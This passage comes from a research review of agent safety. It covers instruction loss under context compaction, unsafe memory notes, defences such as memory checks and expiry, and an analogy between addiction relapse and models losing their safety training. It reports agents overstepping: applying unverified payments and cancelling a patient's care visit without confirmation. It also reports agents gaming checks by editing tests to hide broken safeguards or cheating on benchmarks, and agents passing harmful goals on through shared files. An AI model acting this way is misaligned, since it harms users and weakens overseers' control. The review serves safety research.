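Chen tested seven models with rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then asked them to do what the rule prohibited.

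| What the model had been given | Broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule | 47% |
| The rule, in the full conversation | 0% |
| The rule, followed by compaction | 30% |
| The rule, followed by compaction, with the rule then put back | 0% |

Compaction mostly increased violations of rules that the models knew only from the conversation. Violations of company policies rose from 0% to 50%. For things that models usually refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's Social Security number, the average rise was only 6 points. Compaction doesn't change the model's weights, where safety training is stored. This is an important advantage of training over instructions, despite the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

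Newer agents lose instructions too. Salle and colleagues gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, even though the agents had been told to keep important constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The agents' task scores mostly didn't depend on how often they compacted, so a developer who looked only at the scores would miss the loss.

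The cheating began before the first summary, so the missing rules did not explain it. An agent that is already cheating may have little reason to write down the rule against it.

In 44 real coding sessions, summaries left out 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build from its own files, but the others may exist only in the conversation.

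*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the cause is rewriting the context rather than shortening it. It cites a study in which agents did just as well when placeholders replaced old tool results as when a model summarized them, but those agents always kept their original instructions. Wang and colleagues' five-turn method rewrote nothing and still lost every instruction, so the important factor is whether the instruction itself stays in the context.

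The simplest fix is to store instructions separately and add them back after each summary. When Wang and colleagues did this, more than 90% of the instructions survived. In Chen's experiment, adding them back took about 47 tokens, and the agents still completed 99% of the actions the rules allowed. *RECAP* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the agent keeps its full original task instructions alongside the summary.

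Repeating an instruction after compaction doesn't always restore its full effect. In the email experiment, it reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so the repeated instruction would have conflicted with the summary.

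## Restricting what a model remembers between sessions

A new session clears the earlier conversation from a model's context, but an agent with memory can carry part of it over. Those memories can make the agent less safe on later tasks even when nobody has tampered with them. Turning memory off prevents this but also takes away everything useful the agent would have remembered. More selective restrictions often discard too many useful memories, and some remain untested.

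### How a memory reaches a later session

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows each step. A user asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results from a project folder. The agent warned that it couldn't undo the deletion and asked whether to go ahead. The user said yes and added that there was no need to check.

1. **Writing.** The agent wrote a note about the user: "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". It mentioned deletions only as an example.
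2. **Storing.** The note went into a text file that outlasted the session.
3. **Retrieving.** When a new session began, the software loaded the whole file. Systems with larger memories often search for entries that resemble the new request instead.
4. **Placing in context.** The model read the note just before the user's next request, which was to apply the month-end payment settings.

Those settings would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent applied them in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

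### Mistakes that grow with memory

An agent's record over several months can't show whether memory causes its mistakes, because its work changes too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from an Enron mailbox, from the period before the company collapsed. Unsafe replies accumulated both with and without memory, as the emails became more frequent and more sensitive.

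To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a snapshot of it after every 200 messages and tested each snapshot with the same 40 emails. The agent couldn't save anything during a test, so one test couldn't affect the next. A copy with no memory answered the same emails. The researchers attributed an unsafe reply to memory only when the copy without memory replied safely and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

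In one case, the assistant's memory combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

The researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on about 4,000 invented messages for each of two offices, a medical practice and a university registrar. In the invented offices, short-term memory, which keeps only the most recent items, mostly led to unsafe replies in 10% to 20% of tests, however long the history. Designs that search the whole history for similar items got worse as it grew, and several gave unsafe replies in 30% to 50% of tests. Designs that often retrieve summaries also tended to do worse. On the Enron emails, the rates were about 5% to 15%.

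These rates are too high to take at face value. Some of the tests used emails that had already caused a failure in a pilot run, although randomly chosen emails showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The AI judge also raised many false alarms. People checked 161 cases that it had attributed to memory and agreed with only 81.

The judge wrongly flagged about 17% of safe replies written with memory and 5% of those written without it, so its errors explain part of the gap between the two. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors don't increase as memory grows, which they would have to do to create the trend.

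In a second experiment, the researchers planted unique passwords and keys in a coding agent's files so that they could detect any exposure with a simple text search instead of a judge. They kept the agent's risky note about how to do a task and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated developer records around it. Exposures became more common as they added more text, in all seven combinations of model and software. A filter that removed only harmful memories would have left the added records in place.

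The researchers also tested whether the order of events mattered by shuffling the office messages, first in blocks of 50 and then individually. The upward trend largely persisted in both cases, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. The clearest exception was MemTree, which merges related memories into a tree of summaries. Its rate fell substantially when the researchers shuffled the messages individually.

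### Small permissions and large risks

Liang and colleagues studied what happens when an agent carries a reasonable instruction into the wrong task. They gave agents 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, using one of six wordings. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note.

In a new session, the agent faced one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200 of them, looking into the request would reveal a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would reveal the problem. An AI judge rated how much was at stake on a ten-point scale, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9.

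Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. This happened even though both had instructions to be careful with risky or irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

The agents applied the permission well beyond coding. With the note from the deletion chore, Sonnet canceled a patient's home care visit because her family would be there, even though the visit included eye drops that her son had no training to give. The agents also skipped checks they could have run themselves, although the user had only asked them to stop interrupting.

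The researchers designed these tasks to expose the problem, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The agents also loaded a short memory automatically, whereas a real agent may have to choose what to load from years of notes.

### Overgeneralizing when writing and reading

An agent can record a user's instruction too broadly when it writes the note. The user let the agent skip a question during one clean-up, but the agent recorded this as a rule for every action. Of 599 such notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. Similarly, when users said to prioritize speed on a chore, only 32 of 575 notes limited that priority to the chore.

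An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate memory. A note might record that the user let it delete a scratch file without confirmation, and the agent might infer that this user never wants to confirm anything.

To separate the two errors, Liang and colleagues gave some agents the full transcript of the chore instead of a note. A transcript can't broaden what the user said, so any harm it causes must come from how the agent reads it. The table gives the rate of unsafe actions in the 200 tasks where the agent should have asked the user, averaged across coding and everyday tasks.

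| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, notes led to 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as transcripts when the task involved a single item. Transcripts probably did less harm because they show how minor the original chore was, while a note often records the permission without the circumstances.

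That advantage disappeared for three of the five models when the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that were marked as reviewed but included a harmful one. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either kind of memory. The researchers don't know why batches have this effect.

Wording the notes better is unlikely to solve the problem alone. Notes that an AI judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, far less often than the Claude models, but its notes still made it less safe.

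### No model resisted every kind of note

In another experiment, agents repaired ten outdated software tests. The code was right, so changing the tests was the correct fix. The agents then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights. They couldn't edit the code and should have reported the problem, but many changed the test so that it passed.

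The researchers also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

| Model | Hid the broken safeguard: no memory | Transcript | Own notes | Rise in cheating on ImpossibleBench with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% | 4 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% | 19 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% | 16 points |
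| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% | 45 points |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1 point |

Sonnet 4.6 was among the worst models for hiding broken safeguards, but its cheating on ImpossibleBench barely rose. Opus 4.8 did fairly well on the permission tasks but had by far the largest increase in cheating.

Fable 5 looks almost unaffected in these tests, partly because of how the researchers counted runs that were cut short. In the safeguard test, a safety filter stopped 39% of its sessions with notes, and the researchers counted these as not hiding the problem. On ImpossibleBench, they counted runs that reached the message limit as not cheating. Among runs that finished, Fable's cheating rate rose from 22% to 34%.

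Fable was also vulnerable to a different kind of note, from conversations in which users described a setback caused by feedback that had missed their errors. With these notes, Fable claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory. Other users had asked for kindness after a painful event. With notes from those conversations, Sonnet 4.6 chose the user's poem over a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%.

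### Comparing the restrictions

Liang and colleagues suggest several remedies but tested none. They came closest when they added unrelated facts about the user to the memory file before the chore. With about 2,300 characters of these facts, Sonnet 4.6's unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%, because fewer of its notes stated a general rule. Most of the other models showed no consistent benefit.

The table applies the main restrictions to the note that led to the $1.2 million payment.

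| Restriction | Would it stop the payment? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Yes | Measured |
| Separate memory for each user | No, because the note and the request involve the same user | Measured, but for leaks between users |
| Separate memory for each task | Yes, if payments and clean-ups count as different tasks | Proposed |
| Expiry | Only if the note expires first | Proposed, with some indirect evidence |
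| Notes that state their scope | Only if the agent respects the scope | Indirect evidence, mostly discouraging |
| A check when the agent writes | Yes, if it catches the broad rule | Measured on what agents store |
| A check at retrieval | Yes, if it recognizes that the note doesn't apply | Measured on other kinds of mistakes |

Turning off the memory tool may not stop information from passing between sessions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory. Some agents passed the goals on to later agents through shared files.

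**Isolation.** The same survey describes tests with invented users in which one user's information leaked to another because the system searched everyone's memories together. Storing each user's memories separately, filtering them by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each blocked these leaks. But an assistant in a medical office also needs a separate memory for each patient, since the same staff ask about all of them.

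*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends separating sensitive memories by user, task and level of access, though it reports no experiment. Separating memories by task would address the payment mistake more directly, but someone has to decide where one task ends and another begins.

**Expiry.** Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend time limits on memories. *MemSecBench* (2026) shows why they are needed with the example of a temporary instruction that becomes a permanent rule after the memory loses its time limit. The best evidence that expiry could help is the low, steady rate with short-term memory, though that design drops items when it runs out of space, not on a set date.

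Deleting notes after a set time offers no protection while they are new. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 each hid more than half of the broken safeguards after one repair session. Deletion may also come too late if the agent has already copied a note's content elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair everything derived from a bad memory.

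Agents often ignore the limits stated in a saved note, so separate software could enforce them. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a system that retrieves a memory only if its type, authority and scope fit the request. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking, just before an agent acts, whether the memories behind the action carry enough authority for its level of risk. A remembered permission to delete a file would then not authorize a $1.2 million transfer, but the agent could still use that memory for low-risk tasks.

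Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, tested a check that reviews changes to an agent's memory after each conversation and reverses risky ones. They scored each change by how much it weakened the need for permission, expanded tool use or made the agent more independent. In ordinary conversations with no attacker, the four models they tested still stored many risky changes.

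In the strongest version of the check, three AI models voted on each change. This cut the average harm score, which had ranged from 4.4 to 6.4 depending on the agent's model, to at most 0.14, and it cost less than half a cent per conversation. But it also reversed 49% to 61% of harmless changes. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user about doubtful changes instead of reversing them. That could preserve useful memories, but a user who has just asked for fewer questions may approve everything.

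The study measured what agents stored but not what they did afterward. *The Memory Trap* found that narrow-looking notes still led to unsafe actions, which is a reason for caution here.

### Checking memories at retrieval

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of a check at retrieval. Each of its 500 tests paired a question with memories about an invented user. Some tested whether an unrelated memory distorted the answer, some whether the model went along with a belief the user had expressed earlier, and some whether it used a helpful memory.

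One filter compared each memory with the question and let through only those above a set level of similarity. Another used a separate model to choose which memories to let through.

| What the model saw | An unrelated memory distorted the answer | The model went along with a stored belief | The model failed to make full use of helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All memories | 50% | 88% | About 20% |
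| Only memories at least 60% similar | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Memories chosen by another model | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |

Using the strict similarity filter was nearly the same as having no memory. Similarity is a poor guide to usefulness, because a memory that the user is vegetarian can help with planning a weekend in Lisbon but may look nothing like the request. The separate model kept more of the useful memories but did little to filter out the stored beliefs, perhaps because those often concern the subject of the question.

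The researchers searched for tests that would make models fail, and in the first two columns they counted a failure if any of three answers went wrong. The failure rates are therefore higher than a user would normally see, but the tradeoff is still clear.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested a check that predicts whether the retrieved memories will lead to an unsafe reply. It caught 97% of such cases in the medical office and 98% in the registrar's office, but a rough calculation from the published scores suggests that about half of its warnings in the medical office and 60% in the registrar's office were false. They suggest that after a warning, the agent could drop the suspicious memories, answer without any memory or ask for verification. They measured only the predictions, so the effect of these responses on safety and usefulness is unknown.

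### What forgetting costs

The harm from forgetting depends on what the agent forgets. If it forgets that a user doesn't want to confirm small deletions, the user has to answer another question. If it forgets a user's food allergy or a safety lesson, the result could be serious. Suppose an agent once ran a clean-up script on a live database, and the user told it never to do so again. After a reset, nothing in the agent's memory would stop it from repeating the mistake.

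Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often models missed useful preferences and facts, but none of these experiments measured how often agents repeated a harmful mistake because they had forgotten a correction. Leaving out these repeated mistakes can make a restriction look safer than it is.

Developers could let permissions expire sooner than prohibitions, since an unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unauthorized action. Even then, they couldn't assume every cautious memory is safe to keep. The notes that made Fable 5 reject sound arguments came from users who had only asked it to be more careful.

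## How far the comparison between addiction and models holds

Addiction research is a good source of tests for model safeguards, but it doesn't predict the results well. Simulated learners can relapse much as rats do, but language models seem to keep their old behavior for a different reason. Models also lack several of the problems that make both exposure and avoidance hard for patients.

### Simulated learners that relapse

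Some simulated learners go through the same training, extinction and testing as rats. The simplest ones can't relapse because they store a value for each action, and when the reward stops, that value falls until none of the original learning is left to return.

In *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal*, Redish, Jensen and colleagues (2007) added a second process that sorts the learner's observations into situations. As in the latent-cause models described earlier, the learner keeps the value it learned in the old situation and relapses when it recognizes that situation again. Redish and colleagues applied this idea to addiction and problem gambling.

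That learner shows renewal because its designers gave it a way to tell situations apart. *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (Walther, Diekmann et al., 2021) describes a learner that was given only camera images. A simulated robot ran through a T-shaped maze under red light, where the left arm gave a much larger reward than the right. Under white light, both arms gave the same reward, and the robot gradually lost its preference for the left. When the red light came back, the robot went left again, although the extra reward was still missing.

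The robot's network learned by replaying stored records of its past steps. Walther and colleagues varied how many steps it could store and compared the results with an earlier experiment on rats. The score measures how much more often the learner chose the old arm early in the test than late in extinction, so a score of 0.59 means 59% more often.

| Learner | Renewal score |
|---|---|
| Rats | 1.08 |
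| Rats given a drug that alters learning in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory | 0.45 |
| Robot that stored 5,000 steps | 0.59 |
| Robot that stored 150 steps | −0.14 |

With the large memory, the network kept training on old records from the red maze while it gathered new ones from the white maze. To fit both, it had to treat the two lights differently, and its upper layers began to do so during extinction. With the small memory, the network soon lost the old records, and new learning overwrote what it had learned from them.

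The old preference came back less strongly in a third light, and least strongly in the light that looked least like the original. Rats also show less renewal in a new place than in the original one.

Walther and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus supports renewal in animals by replaying memories. The rat results in the table fit that idea, but the drug could have reduced renewal in some other way.

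### Why language models keep old behavior

The robot's relapse depended on replaying its old experiences. Safety training doesn't usually replay examples of a model complying with harmful requests, so if models worked the same way, the training should overwrite the old behavior. But in several experiments described in earlier sections, the old behavior survived.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, offer an explanation. They trained small models on an artificial grammar with six ways to write each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three forms. But when one of those forms appeared earlier in a sequence, the models could still use it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

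The researchers found the same pattern in a model trained on English and French. When trained further on English alone, it stopped writing French in well under 100 steps, but its internal representation of French began to break down only after about 100. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers brought it back before that point, but relearned it much less readily after.

The two kinds of forgetting seem to have different causes. The pressure to stop writing French pushes the weights steadily in one direction, so they move a distance proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. The later loss of the underlying ability comes from random variation between batches of training text. Random movements partly cancel, so the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If the learning rate triples, the behavior should disappear in a third of the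 steps and the ability in a ninth. Experiments with three learning rates matched both predictions.

A language model can keep an old ability without replay because training stopped soon after the behavior changed. Luo and colleagues warn that safety training can suppress a behavior without removing the representations that support it. Much longer training might remove them, but it would probably also weaken other abilities that the training text doesn't use. Most of the evidence comes from small models and concerns languages and grammar rather than refusals. In larger models that write code, the researchers found the pattern only in some cases.

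Two learners can therefore relapse in the same way for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help the other. Clearing the robot's stored records would prevent renewal, but a language model in ordinary fine-tuning has no such records to clear.

### Learning a better response

Adversarial training gives the model a safe answer to replace the harmful one, so it is closer to exposure with coping skills than to basic cue exposure. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of the Relationship between Positive Outcome Expectancies and Gambling* describes a relapse prevention model in which how people cope with a high-risk situation, such as an argument or social pressure, helps determine whether they lapse. A trained refusal similarly helps determine whether a risky prompt leads to a harmful answer.

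This difference favors training over restriction. It also means that the weak results of basic cue exposure are not good evidence against adversarial training. The better results with coping skills are not good evidence for it either, because they came from two trials with weak comparison treatments.

A better response doesn't necessarily replace the old one, though. Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, used rewards to train a simulated agent to go left in a maze under white light, then right under blue light. When they restored the white light and the reward on the left, the agent immediately went left again. The reward would eventually have retaught the old response, but the immediate switch suggests that the agent had kept it.

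Practice is also safer for a model than for a patient. If a model gives a harmful answer in a sealed test, its weights stay the same, and the developers can delete the conversation. One of the best arguments for avoidance in people is that a failed test can do harm, and this mostly doesn't apply to models. It does apply during reinforcement learning, where a harmful answer that earns a high score becomes more likely.

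### Attackers who search for a weakness

People recovering from addiction are rarely in surroundings designed to make them relapse, whereas someone attacking a model sets out to make it fail and can try hundreds of approaches in an afternoon. A drug dealer who keeps calling an old customer also applies deliberate pressure, but can't try that many approaches so quickly.

Suppose a safeguard fails in 1% of contexts. A person with the same failure rate who met ten risky situations at random would have about a 10% chance of lapsing at least once. An attacker who tried 500 random contexts on the model would have more than a 99% chance of finding one where the safeguard fails, and an attacker who searched well would need fewer attempts.

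A relapse rate is an average over the situations patients happen to meet. Attackers look for situations where a safeguard fails, so we can't use a relapse rate to predict how well the safeguard will resist them. This difference favors restriction where developers can limit the number of attempts or keep an attacker's text away from an agent's decisions. Restriction doesn't help when the attacker has a copy of the weights, because they can run the model without the restrictions.

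Ordinary users are more like a patient's surroundings than attackers are. The agents whose notes led them to skip confirmations, for example, faced no attacker. Average failure rates are more useful in such cases, though they still have to be measured in models.

### Time and erasure

A drug user's craving in response to cues can grow during abstinence, but a stored model doesn't change with time. We therefore can't use the growth of craving to predict that a model will become less safe while developers keep harmful prompts away from it.

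Developers can also delete a model's context or load an earlier copy of its weights, while a patient who avoids bars still has the old memories. This difference makes the case for restriction stronger for models than for patients.

For a model, the nearest equivalent to waiting is reading unrelated text within a conversation. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) studied models with linear attention, which store associations in a running summary as they read. One version, DeltaNet, updates that summary using a rule mathematically the same as the Rescorla-Wagner rule from the section on relapse. Qiao proved that in a single summary of this kind, an extinguished association can't recover while the model reads unrelated items.

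Real models have many interacting parts, so Qiao also tested 60 small trained models. The largest average recovery in any setting was 0.29% of the original response. One setting at first seemed to show an 8% recovery, but this disappeared when Qiao compared the extinguished cue with one the model had never seen and kept the test within the text lengths used in training.

These results cover only what a model learns from text in its context, not how fine-tuning changes its weights. The models had at most two layers, and softmax attention, the standard kind in language models, does not exactly match any of the animal-learning rules.

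A model can become less safe in practice even if its weights stay the same, because people develop new attacks. For example, the newer attack described in the section on adversarial training defeated a model trained with an older defense. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests as new attacks appear, even if they never retrain the model.

### Withdrawal, supply and effort

The relapse prevention model also lists physical withdrawal, dependence, family history and social support as influences on relapse. None of these has an established counterpart in a language model. The comparison can still be useful, since researchers apply the same framework to gambling, which involves no drug. But the missing counterparts limit what we can learn about models from people who moved away from their old surroundings.

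The Vietnam veterans also lost access to cheap heroin, and the Oxford House residents moved into stable housing, whereas shortening a conversation changes only what the model reads. Success in those groups is therefore poor evidence that restricting a model's context will work.

Taking away an agent's ability to act may be the closest equivalent to cutting off a drug supply. An agent that can't send money can't make a harmful payment, whatever it has read or learned. This protection is separate from both safety training and context restriction, and the studies of veterans arguably support it better than they support either of those.

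Treatment also takes effort from patients, and many in the earlier studies turned down a move or dropped out of exposure therapy. Software can remove a risky message every time without the model's cooperation, and a model can't drop out of training. So even if patients refuse or quit a treatment, the equivalent method may still work in a model.

This favors restriction somewhat more, because patients have to keep avoiding their triggers long after exposure therapy would have ended. But restriction also deprives users of helpful context, and it protects only the products that include it. Safety training changes the weights, so it also protects copies that run elsewhere, at least until someone retrains them.

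### The case for borrowing tests

Addiction researchers have spent decades finding out why a patient who seems better in the clinic relapses at home. Their work gives model developers a list of things to check. For example, a developer familiar with renewal would think to test a corrected model with prompts like those used in its harmful training. When Dubiński and colleagues ran such tests, they found serious failures in models that had looked safe under ordinary prompts.

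Other borrowed tests have been useful. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies psychologists' test for fast relearning to speech models that have lost an earlier language, counting the training steps each model needs to reach a set accuracy. It also swaps layers between networks to find where the relearning advantage comes from.

Qiao used animal research to predict which models would show blocking, where a familiar cue prevents learning about a new one. The prediction was correct, though the effect was small. On a scale where 1 means complete blocking, DeltaNet models averaged 0.08, while models whose update rules don't use prediction errors scored within 0.002 of zero.

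Animal research also suggests experiments that could improve safety training. Paskewitz and colleagues note that exposure may work better in surroundings similar to those where the fear began. Kappel and Cheng's agent fits that idea, because extinction under the original light overwrote its habit. Developers could give two copies of a misbehaving model the same corrective training, one with its original harmful prompts and the other with ordinary prompts, and then test both copies with both kinds of prompt.

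Another experiment could adapt gradual extinction, which reduced the return of fear in the study described earlier. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* predicts a similar benefit if the cue sometimes goes unrewarded from the start. Developers could first train a model on a mixture of good and bad answers to the same kind of prompt, then phase out the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues' mixed training didn't test this, because their good and bad examples came from visibly different kinds of conversation.

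If these ideas fail, developers will have used some computing time on unreleased models, but they will still have learned something about those models.

### The case for relying on model experiments

The main objection to the comparison is that similar behavior can have different causes. Anselme and Güntürkün argue that relapse in animals, from honeybees to humans, evolved because lost food often comes back. Language models have no such evolutionary history. When a model returns to its old behavior, the cause may be shallow fine-tuning, a misleading prompt or a bad note in its memory. Developers have to find out which, and they can't do that from studies of rats.

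The comparison is also flexible enough to fit almost any result. If a model becomes unsafe after harmless fine-tuning, we can call this either spontaneous recovery or reacquisition. If it stays safe, we can point to the patients who stayed sober after exposure treatment. Researchers can use the comparison to make predictions only if they choose the parallel before they see the result.

Direct evidence is also much easier to get for models than for people. Developers can give identical copies of a model different treatments, test them in thousands of contexts and repeat the experiment. Trials with patients are slow, can harm participants and often lose many of them. Developers have little reason to infer a model's behavior from such trials when they could test the model itself.

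Researchers can also come up with good ideas without addiction studies. Qian and colleagues based layered unlearning on the "Swiss cheese" approach to safety, which combines several imperfect defenses so that one covers the gaps in another. Their method resembles inhibitory learning in animals, but they reached it through engineering.

These are good reasons to rely on model experiments to determine whether a safeguard works. Addiction research may still help developers choose which experiments to run, since thousands of ordinary tests can miss the one context that brings the old behavior back. But until someone directly compares training and restriction in models, developers shouldn't choose between them based on which has worked better for patients.
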